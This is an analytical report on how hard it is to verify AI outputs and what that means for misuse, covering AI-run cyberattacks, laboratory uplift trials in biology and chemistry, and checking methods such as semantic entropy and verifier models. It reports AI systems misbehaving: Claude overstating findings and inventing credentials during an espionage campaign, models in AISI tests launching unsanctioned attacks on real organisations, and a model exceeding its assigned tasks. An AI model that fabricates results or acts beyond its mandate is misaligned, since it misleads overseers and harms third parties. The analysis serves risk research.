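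Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, then decided whether to move from studying a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. In one of the report's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. Even at ten minutes of review per hour of Claude's work, one person could supervise six such operations at once.

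Claude's mistakes limited this saving. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to validate all its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anyone who tries a false credential on the target learns at once that it doesn't work. The target's response can't reveal that a "discovery" is worthless, because the document is real and Claude was wrong only about its importance. Checking for errors about access probably took much less effort than checking for errors about value.

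Anthropic doesn't say how many false claims there were or how long validation took, so outsiders can't tell how much the errors slowed the group down. Ten minutes is very little time to check hours of work by a model that often exaggerates. Either software did most of the checking, or the operators accepted much of the work unchecked, in which case they may have passed errors on to whoever ordered the espionage.

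### Doubts about the report

Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Maschmeyer (2026) collects their objections in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare. The researchers found it odd that the report left out the technical details such reports normally include, which other companies could have used to look for the same intruders. One suggestion was that the story might be made up. Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, adds that a company selling an AI model has a reason to play up the model's abilities.

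The missing details are a weakness, and Anthropic didn't name the victims either, so outsiders can't confirm the intrusions. It based the 80% to 90% estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which measure how much work Claude did but not how important that work was. Choosing 30 targets, for example, takes a person very little effort but determines what the operation is for.

The commercial motive casts less doubt on the passage about Claude's errors, because a company that wanted to advertise its model's abilities had no obvious reason to invent a tendency to fabricate findings. It did have some reason to reassure readers that full automation was still some way off, but language models show the same weakness in many other uses.

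Kevin Beaumont, a veteran security researcher whom Maschmeyer quotes, thought the operational impact "should likely be zero", because the group relied on well-known tools that existing defences can detect. That applies to organisations with good defences that work as intended. If even a few of the intrusions happened, some large organisations did not have such defences.

Maschmeyer also reads the high failure rate as a sign that automation is ineffective, and concludes that the group would most likely have failed if it had wanted one particular high-value target. With one success in six, an attack on any single target was indeed likely to fail. But one can't tell from the failure rate whether AI made the group less effective, because nobody knows how many of the same 30 organisations a human team would have got into, or how long it would have taken.

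### Whether unreliability favours the attacker

Like *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, CNAS argues that attackers can tolerate unreliable models better than defenders can. If a company's defensive model takes 10,000 actions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, each error disrupting normal work, the model causes ten disruptions a day. An attacker whose model fails 999 times in 1,000 may be satisfied with the one success.

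The difference is largest for attackers who don't care who else they hurt. CNAS gives two examples that didn't involve AI. Stuxnet, malware designed to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, spread beyond its target despite its makers' efforts to contain it, but caused only modest disruption elsewhere. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and caused billions of dollars in losses. An attacker has no financial reason to prevent such losses unless they lead to retaliation or arrest.

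AI agents can also stray from their targets. In 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, two of the models launched 19 unsanctioned attacks on real people and organisations, 17 of which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. These were tests and not misuse, but an intelligence service could hardly use an agent that might attack strangers and draw attention to itself, though a criminal gang might not mind.

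CNAS expects AI to favour defenders slightly for now. It says it gives more space to the possibility that AI will favour attackers because the consequences would be so serious, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger.

Maschmeyer thinks errors hurt attackers more than defenders. In his theory, attackers depend on deception, because they have to get in and manipulate systems unnoticed, while defenders depend on detection. He argues that language models are good at detecting patterns and poor at original, deceptive work. As the stakes rise, targets have better defences and intruders need more cunning, so a model's mistakes become more likely to expose the intruders. He accepts that AI lets attackers do more with less, but doubts that it makes them more effective at reaching a difficult goal.

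One of his examples is a breach of the Mexican government in early 2026, in which a small group of activists used Claude and ChatGPT to take more than 150 gigabytes of data. They had to guide the models through more than 1,000 prompts, so human speed still limited them. A month earlier, another group had taken more than 15 times as much data from the same government without AI, so the breach wasn't unusually large. The comparison is weaker evidence of how effective the breach was, since a few pages of important correspondence can matter more than a terabyte of routine records, and the small group may have achieved something it couldn't have done without AI.

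The claim that models are poor at deception is also weaker than it sounds. In Gressel and colleagues' romance-baiting experiment, a model deceived people for a week and won more trust than a human did. Deceiving a person takes different skills from hiding in a network, but the result makes it harder to argue that language models are inherently poor at deception.

CNAS and Maschmeyer disagree less than their conclusions suggest. CNAS's argument is strongest when failures go unnoticed and any victim will do (the top row of the table), while Maschmeyer's is strongest when the attacker wants one well-defended target and a single failure can ruin the operation (the bottom row). He too expects cybercriminals to benefit, mostly at the expense of small organisations that can't afford good defences. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that such organisations may have been safer in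 the past because attacks needed skilled people at most stages, which limited the number of attacks. If AI replaces those people, targets that were never worth an expert's time may become worth attacking.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University examines nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's. He concludes that there is no single answer to which side AI favors, because it depends on conditions, several of which concern errors and repetition.

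An attacker's chance of getting in depends partly on how much its knowledge overlaps with the defender's. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and closes a million possible ways in, and a weaker attacking AI that finds only a thousand. The attacker needs just one that the defender missed. If each of the thousand has an independent 99.9% chance of being already closed, there is still a 63% chance that at least one is open. But if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does, all thousand fail, no matter how often the attacker retries.

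An unreliable model is also much less useful to an attacker who must succeed repeatedly than to one who needs to succeed only once. A thief who wants to copy a database may need to get in only once, while a spy who wants to stay in a network for months may have to get back in every time the defenders throw them out.

If AI makes attacks ten times as common, defenders have to cut the success rate to a tenth of what it was to keep the number of break-ins the same. But each extra attempt gives defenders another chance to trace the attacker. Lohn thinks AI could help defenders respond faster, although they have to be careful in ways attackers don't. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many industries.

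### False reporting in late 2026

Anthropic thought in November 2025 that models' false claims were still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A year later, these errors no longer prevented every such attack. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google's analysts had found what they believe was the first attack run by AI with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google had not seen such an attack at the time of an earlier assessment, covered in eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

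These attackers depended less on accurate reports from their system than the spies of 2025 did. The system seems to have looked for any website it could get into, so the attackers could check nearly all of its work from the targets' responses. Nobody had to decide during the operation whether a document was secret.

Tests show a similar change in what models can do alone. One of AISI's simulated company networks requires 32 steps, which would take human experts about 20 hours. gentic.news reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, while an earlier version had managed three. If the steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from about 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to double the completion rate.

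That network had weak defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers a harder network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against computer intrusion, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them.

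GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but at that price the difference hardly matters to somebody who can try again. If every run cost $50, even a model that succeeded once in 100 runs would cost only about $5,000 in computing per success.

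Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. Since nobody was there to notice a mistake, q was effectively zero, so the result can't refute Maschmeyer's claim, in the dispute about deception, that errors give intruders away.

The same models failed more often in tests on real software and hardware, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level. In a separate set of 22 short tasks, some of which tested whether the model could avoid detection, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once. This scoring is generous for the detection tasks, because an intruder caught on the first attempt may not get another.

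None of these scores measures false reporting. The organisers of an exercise can check whether a model reached its goal, so a model that wrongly claims success fails. The high completion rates show that false claims didn't stop the models from reaching such a goal, but not how often a model would exaggerate the value of stolen documents. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at "communicating transparently", and that independent tests found it going beyond its assigned tasks. Neither observation gives a rate of false claims during an intrusion. Testers could measure that rate by asking a model to report what it took from a simulated network and why it mattered, then comparing the report with what was there.

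Incident reports confirm that AI-assisted attacks succeed, but they can't show how often. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) covers the country's first five confirmed attacks that used AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. That 80% is not a reliable estimate of how often such attacks succeed, because a successful break-in is far more likely to be investigated than a failed attempt.

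*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, listed 289 reported attacks by 17 November 2026, and AI use was confirmed in 146 of them. AI ran 25 of the attacks by itself and 67 semi-autonomously, and it assisted a person in the other 197. Autonomous and semi-autonomous attacks together made up 16% of the incidents in 2025 and 45% of those in 2026 so far. Attackers may have become more willing to leave the work to a model, or investigators may have become better at recognising when they do. People were still closely involved in most of the recorded attacks and could catch a model's false claims.

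Automation can also make an attack easier to notice. Otto reports that the tools Google studied traded stealth for speed and left obvious traces. These traces help a defender only if somebody reacts in time. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack on an internet provider in which the intruders compromised three servers within 13 minutes. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning is too late to prevent such an attack, though it may be able to work out what happened. For a fast attack, q therefore includes only the failures that defenders notice and act on within minutes.

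Wrong outputs remain common even where attacks succeed. After the makers of a widely used programming language fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of programs that supposedly exploited them appeared within days. Google found that most didn't work and were probably written by AI. An attacker can try them on a target and discard the failures. A defender doesn't need to find out which ones work, because installing the fix protects against all of them. Maschmeyer's forecast that AI will favour defenders depends on organisations installing such fixes promptly, and he warns that bureaucracy and divided responsibilities often cause delays.

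## Misuse in which checking is slow and needs expertise: biology and chemistry

Somebody who tries a model's suggestion on a computer network often learns at once whether it worked. In biology and chemistry, the only sure test is usually an experiment, which can take days or weeks and needs equipment, materials and skill. An expert can recognise many wrong suggestions by reading them, but the novices who most need a model's help can't. This difficulty in checking seems to have limited how much models help novices in the laboratory, although the best evidence is about models from mid-2025.

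### Why a failed experiment teaches a novice little

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University, has recorded oral histories of cold-war bioweapons programmes. She argues that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad, according to The Economist's *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026).

A novice can learn little from a failed experiment about whether a model's advice was bad, because novices often fail with good advice too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model's instructions for an experiment are right, and that wrong instructions always fail. With right instructions, an expert succeeds 95% of the time and a novice 20% of the time. After one failure, the expert can be 95% sure that the instructions were wrong, while the novice can be only 56% sure. The novice would have to fail 14 times in a row to be as sure as the expert is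 after one failure. If each attempt takes a week, that would take more than three months.

These figures are invented, and real experiments often give partial results that point to the step that went wrong. But people learn to interpret partial results mostly by working in a laboratory.

Slow tests also raise the cost of each recognised success, so a more accurate model helps far more than a cheaper one.

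### The largest laboratory trial

Researchers measure a model's help as uplift, or how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet. The largest public test of uplift in a real laboratory is a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so blocked answers probably don't explain the results.

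The participants had five tasks that together resembled making a virus but involved only a harmless one. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Models gave no detectable advantage on this, the trial's main measure, but with only nine successes in total, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.62 times that rate. At the upper end, models would raise the completion rate to about 17%.

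Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial around completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The forecasters were clearly too optimistic about novices in general, but the trial is weaker evidence that they were wrong about the effect of models.

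Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with AI would succeed 1.42 times as often on a typical task as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but it is also compatible with no benefit or a small loss. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it less convincing than a planned comparison.

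Models helped most clearly with keeping cells alive. In the group with models, 68.8% of people managed this, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

People with models also got further overall. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps aren't independent. A group that gets ahead early in a task is likely to stay ahead in the later steps. Still, somebody who gets further in eight weeks might finish with more time.

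### Faster requests, but no better ones

The group with models did less well on a task assembling pieces of DNA. The models had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, and they frequently got both wrong. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the right ones about as often. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told The Economist that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

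This result could mean that novices couldn't recognise bad advice, or just that the models were worse at this task than at explaining how to look after cells. The trial didn't measure how many wrong recommendations participants noticed. To count the errors they missed, researchers would have to compare each participant's conversations with what the participant did next. Luca Righetti, another author of the trial, lists this as an unsolved problem in an essay for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He asks how researchers can go through hundreds of pages to find where a model gave wrong advice.

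Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Novices can apparently learn that a model is unreliable without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong.

Heavy users of the models were no more likely to succeed at the cell task than light users. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text. A video also lets novices check what they see against what they should be seeing.

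The trial made some things easier than they would be for somebody working alone. It supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and let participants work on them separately. It also sent samples for outside analysis and returned the results within a day, which did some of the checking for participants. In other ways the trial was harder than real life, because participants couldn't study at home and had only eight weeks, while a determined person might spend years.

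Righetti also told The Economist that people shouldn't dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded. Five of the nine who completed the core tasks did so without a model, so inexperience made the tasks hard but not impossible.

In an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with only ten participants, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) found some signs that a model helped novices with a laboratory task, but no statistically significant difference. The participants also lost time to incorrect answers.

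### Larger gains on a screen

Models help novices much more when the task is to answer questions on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper also describes a roughly fourfold gain on one test as the most extreme case, so the gain on a typical test was probably smaller than 4.16-fold.

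On three of the four tests that had expert scores, the novices with models did better than experts without them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Even so, people with no background in biology could answer questions that had previously required years of training.

Yet the novices often did worse with models than the models did alone. According to The Economist, experts averaged 22% on one difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting, novices with models averaged 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices had used older models, which exaggerates the gap. But Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with models from the period of their study, and concluded that participants weren't getting the best out of the models.

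Novices therefore seem to accept some wrong answers because they can't spot the errors, and to miss some right ones because they ask the question badly or choose a different answer. In the medical trial described earlier, people using chatbots also named the right condition much less often than the chatbots did alone.

The two studies are compatible. A wrong answer on a written test loses one mark and doesn't affect the next question, but one wrong choice in a laboratory can ruin every later step, and someone without practice can fail even with good advice. Hong and colleagues add that experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice at a laboratory bench may not know what to ask.

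Zhang and colleagues conclude that more people could now obtain enough rare knowledge to attempt harmful misuse. Their results support the claim that more people could obtain this knowledge, but don't show how many of them could turn an answer into a working experiment.

### What experts notice

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic had biology and chemistry experts, and people from other backgrounds, try to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They mostly used a version without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans.

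The model's first plan tended to be optimistic and to come with assurances that practical obstacles weren't a problem. The model readily revised the plan when challenged. Reviewers found that some figures were wrong by a factor of ten or more and that others were guesses. If a novice challenged everything, the model might drop correct advice too, and the novice would have no way to tell which version was right.

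This finding comes from reviewers' feedback, and Anthropic doesn't say how many errors each kind of user caught. The company notes that some of the problems may be more pronounced in the version without safeguards. The experts disagreed about how useful the model was. Biologists gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

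A separate exercise tested whether a model could make up for missing specialist knowledge. Five teams, each made up of a PhD biologist and someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the teams had a specialist in plant disease. These two teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

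The specialists' remaining advantage was noticing small technical problems, including a trade-off missing from the model's output. Five teams are too few to measure that advantage. The generalists were also trained scientists, so we can learn little about novices from the exercise. The graders read the plans without testing them, so they may have missed flaws that only an experiment would reveal.

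Experts also make serious errors when they work with a model. Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote plans for a virology experiment using Claude Mythos Preview, its leading model in April 2026. Their plans contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results. The Economist reports that PhD-level experts worked faster and wrote better plans with Anthropic's models than with the internet alone, but that every plan still contained errors that would have made it fail.

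It is unclear whether novices or experts gain more. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students, access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. Experts can use more of a model's output because they can discard its mistakes, but novices have more to learn. Both tests with experts involved written plans, and there seems to be no public trial of experts using models in a laboratory.

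### How companies judge the risk

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic harm. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, partly as a precaution. It does not treat the model as having crossed the higher one, partly because the model makes mistakes that take significant expertise to catch.

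In June, Anthropic had called its conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and such attackers can hire people to check the model's work.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that the September conclusion rests mostly on the model's failures in tests run by people. These failures included poor strategic judgement and badly calibrated technical advice. Tests run by people are slow and involve few participants, but automatic tests can be inaccurate. Anthropic plans to retire one of its automatic biology tests because it may pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would. Assessors therefore lack a quick and accurate check, as novices do.

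A newer model, Mythos 5.2, did somewhat better in November 2026. It can save users a great deal of time, but its practical plans were still weak and would probably fail. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no research plan written with a model had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders thought the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

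Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross the higher threshold, but doubts that these tests would give advance warning of a model that did. He expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses.

OpenAI's ratings show a similar difference between computer intrusion and biology. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model the top rating, Critical, for cybersecurity, and Notebookcheck reports that the model has the lower rating of High for biology and chemistry. The two ratings are defined differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much better the model is at one than the other. But faster checking probably contributes to the gap, because software can score intrusion exercises automatically during training, whereas laboratory results take much longer to obtain.

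### Molecules that nobody made

An older experiment in chemistry shows how much faster ideas can be generated than tested. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues used a model built for drug discovery to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It produced 40,000 in six hours, but nobody made or tested any of them. People still cite the figure, for example in *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition.

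The experiment shows that a generative model can propose dangerous-looking molecules very quickly, and that the same tool can serve opposite purposes. It doesn't show how many of the 40,000 molecules were as toxic as predicted, whether anyone could make them, or whether they would work as weapons. Testing them all at a rate of one a day would take about 110 years.

Software can narrow down such a list, but it makes mistakes. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is extremely toxic, and that the software recognises all of these but wrongly accepts 1% of the others. It would then accept about ten wrong candidates for each extremely toxic one. A trained chemist could discard some of the wrong ones by looking at them, and would also know which molecules were impractical to make. A novice without this knowledge may find 40,000 candidates no more useful than ten.

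Researchers often can't test whether such designs would work, because doing so could be dangerous or even illegal. The Economist describes a Microsoft study in which researchers designed 76,000 modified genetic sequences on a computer to test the safety screening at companies that make DNA. The researchers made none of them, after being warned that others might see making them as developing bioweapons. This restraint is sensible, but it means that published counts of dangerous designs rely on predictions rather than tests.

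### Whether the barrier will last

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Some biosecurity researchers think novices' lack of it is a weaker safeguard than people assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center argue that models can help users solve problems in the laboratory and replace know-how that used to take decades to acquire.

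The Active Site trial partly supports them. Experts had expected novices to struggle to keep cells alive because people usually learn this from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. However, few people in either group completed all three core tasks, so a novice who has mastered one basic skill may still be far from able to combine several.

Practice also makes checking easier. In the example where the instructions are 50% reliable, a novice who succeeds 20% of the time with good instructions can be 56% sure after one failure that the instructions were wrong. If practice raises that success rate to 80%, the novice can be 83% sure. This is one reason to worry more about people with some training than about complete beginners. Those with some training may be able to do most of the work, recognise most of the errors, and use the model only for what they don't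 know. The Economist names Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a British think tank, among the researchers particularly concerned about this group.

Better models weaken the barrier in a different way, by leaving fewer errors to catch. The table shows the chance that a user catches every critical error in a plan, assuming that each error is equally easy to catch and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the others.

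| Share of errors the user catches | 7 errors | 4 errors | 1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 66% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 6% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.001% | 0.2% | 20% |

The top row might describe an expert and the bottom row a novice. Going from seven errors to four, roughly the improvement between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, makes little difference to the novice, whose chance stays well below 1%. Going from four errors to one raises it to 20%. Uplift for novices could therefore stay close to zero through several generations of models and then rise quickly. In practice, someone who finds an error may not be able to fix it, and even a perfect plan requires the skill to carry it out.

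Automated laboratories could remove some of the need for that skill. Sandbrink (2023) argued that models would help non-experts more effectively once they became laboratory assistants and autonomous science tools. Reliable machines would also make failed experiments more informative. If a machine carries out good instructions correctly 95% of the time, a novice learns as much from one failed run as the expert does in the earlier example.

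OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio have shown that laboratory feedback can make up for a model's mistakes. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology* reports that the two companies tested GPT-5's suggestions for improving a laboratory process over several rounds, and that some of its new ideas worked. But competent scientists ran the tests in a tightly controlled system with a clear measure of success. A person working alone would have to set up such a system before its feedback could help them.

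*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found five cases of people concealing the country they were in while seeking Claude's help to make pathogens or toxins more potent. These cases are evidence of interest in such help, but they don't establish whether the users could have recognised a wrong answer or carried out a right one.

Even a small rise in the number of capable people could matter, because the possible harm is so large. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a dangerous virus of moderate complexity and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million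 deaths per epidemic. The estimates depend heavily on expert judgement and a few historical cases, so they are better as a guide to which changes matter than as a forecast.

The Active Site trial can't exclude a rise of that size, because the upper end of its confidence interval corresponds to an increase of about 11 percentage points in the share of novices who complete the core tasks. Those tasks were only part of making even a harmless virus, so an equal rise in the ability to make a dangerous one is less likely. But the trial's finding of no significant difference doesn't mean the difference is small enough to ignore.

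Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial before the end of 2026. Torres told The Economist that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences, an error that held back participants in the first trial. The team is also interested in people who are unusually good at using AI. Righetti, in his essay for METR, proposes running such trials about twice a year, because new models appear faster than researchers can test them. The first trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, but he considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

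## Ways to make checking cheaper, and who gains from them

Software can check some outputs far more cheaply than an expert can. It can put the same question to a model several times and compare the answers, look up the sources a model cites, have a second model check the answer, or test a formal proof step by step. Only the formal proof gives near certainty, and only about the property that somebody wrote down. The other methods catch many errors but miss many that a model makes consistently or shares with other models.

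### Comparing several answers

A model that is guessing often changes its answer when somebody asks again, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Semantic entropy turns this inconsistency into a score. It needs only the question, with no source or known answer. Software samples several answers at a temperature above zero, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ)

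where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. Suppose somebody asks a model ten times when a certain bridge opened.

| The ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All say 1932 | 0 |
| Six say 1932, three say 1923, one says 1936 | 0.90 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |

"1932" and "It opened in 1932" belong to the same group, so differences in wording don't raise the score. The user chooses a cut-off and treats any answer that scores above it as suspect. For longer texts, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores one claim at a time, sorting 25 new answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

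This check misses falsehoods that the model repeats consistently. If a model gives the same wrong year 95% of the time, there is a 60% chance that all ten samples will agree on it and the score will be zero, the same as for a well-known fact. If it gives that year only half the time, the chance is about one in 1,000.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested the method on seven sets of questions with four models, usually with ten samples per question. They measured how often a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, which would be 0.5 by chance. For GPT-5.4, the result for standard semantic entropy was between 0.48 and 0.62, so it was no better than chance on some sets. This was mostly because the samples often agreed even when the model hallucinated. On the set of financial summaries, 99% of the questions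 that produced hallucinations had all their samples in one group. Even on deliberately ambiguous questions, the share was 39%.

The way Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers may have made this worse. Their software compared texts by overall similarity, so two summaries that differed in a single figure could end up in the same group. The original method instead checks whether each answer implies the other. *BEACON* (2026) used that method on a different test and still got only 0.595.

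The method also raises false alarms. If a model gives the size of a criminal jury as six in one answer and twelve in another, both answers may be right, because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

Adding other signals, such as the model's token probabilities, helps. For GPT-5.4, the best of 13 methods scored between 0.67 and 0.81 depending on the questions, and no single method was best for all of them. Even a score of 0.81 means that when a sound answer is paired with a hallucinated one, the sound answer looks more suspect in about one pair in five.

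### Checking claims against their sources

A source check, like HalluHard's judge, tests whether a cited source exists and supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were invented. It also cites a 2025 test of research agents in which the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 78% (OpenAI Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search).

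Tests that don't check whether cited sources exist can make a system look better than it is. If 13% of a system's links are invented and 78% of the others support their claims, only 68% of all its links are real and support their claims.

The check also makes mistakes. HalluHard's judge disagreed with human checkers 12% of the time. Suppose a judge gets 12% of supported claims and 12% of unsupported claims wrong, and 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. It would catch 88 of those and miss 12, but it would also flag 108 supported claims, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. The 12% figure probably overstates the error rate of HalluHard's judge, since the human checkers sometimes disagreed with each other too.

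When the check takes place also matters. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors in research systems where a main agent oversees several others that gather material. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the main agent caused 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, most of them citation errors. Checking only the other agents' notes would therefore miss most of the errors.

Checking a claim against its source doesn't show whether the source is right. If a model accurately cites a medical guideline that doctors have abandoned, the claim passes. A summary that leaves out a warning the patient needed also passes, because it contains no false claim to check.

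### Asking a second model

A model verifier receives a question and a proposed answer, usually works through the problem, and then accepts or rejects the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports error rates that differ greatly between verifiers. On one mathematics test, a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. In another study, a model trained to score mathematical answers accepted only 2.0% of the wrong ones but rejected 39.2% of the right ones.

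A verifier's error rate also depends on the model it is checking. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are more plausible. Anyone who measures a verifier once and then upgrades the model it checks could be relying on a badly outdated figure.

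Two models can also make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

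Some of this overlap may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. Also, if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error. This would happen most often with accurate models.

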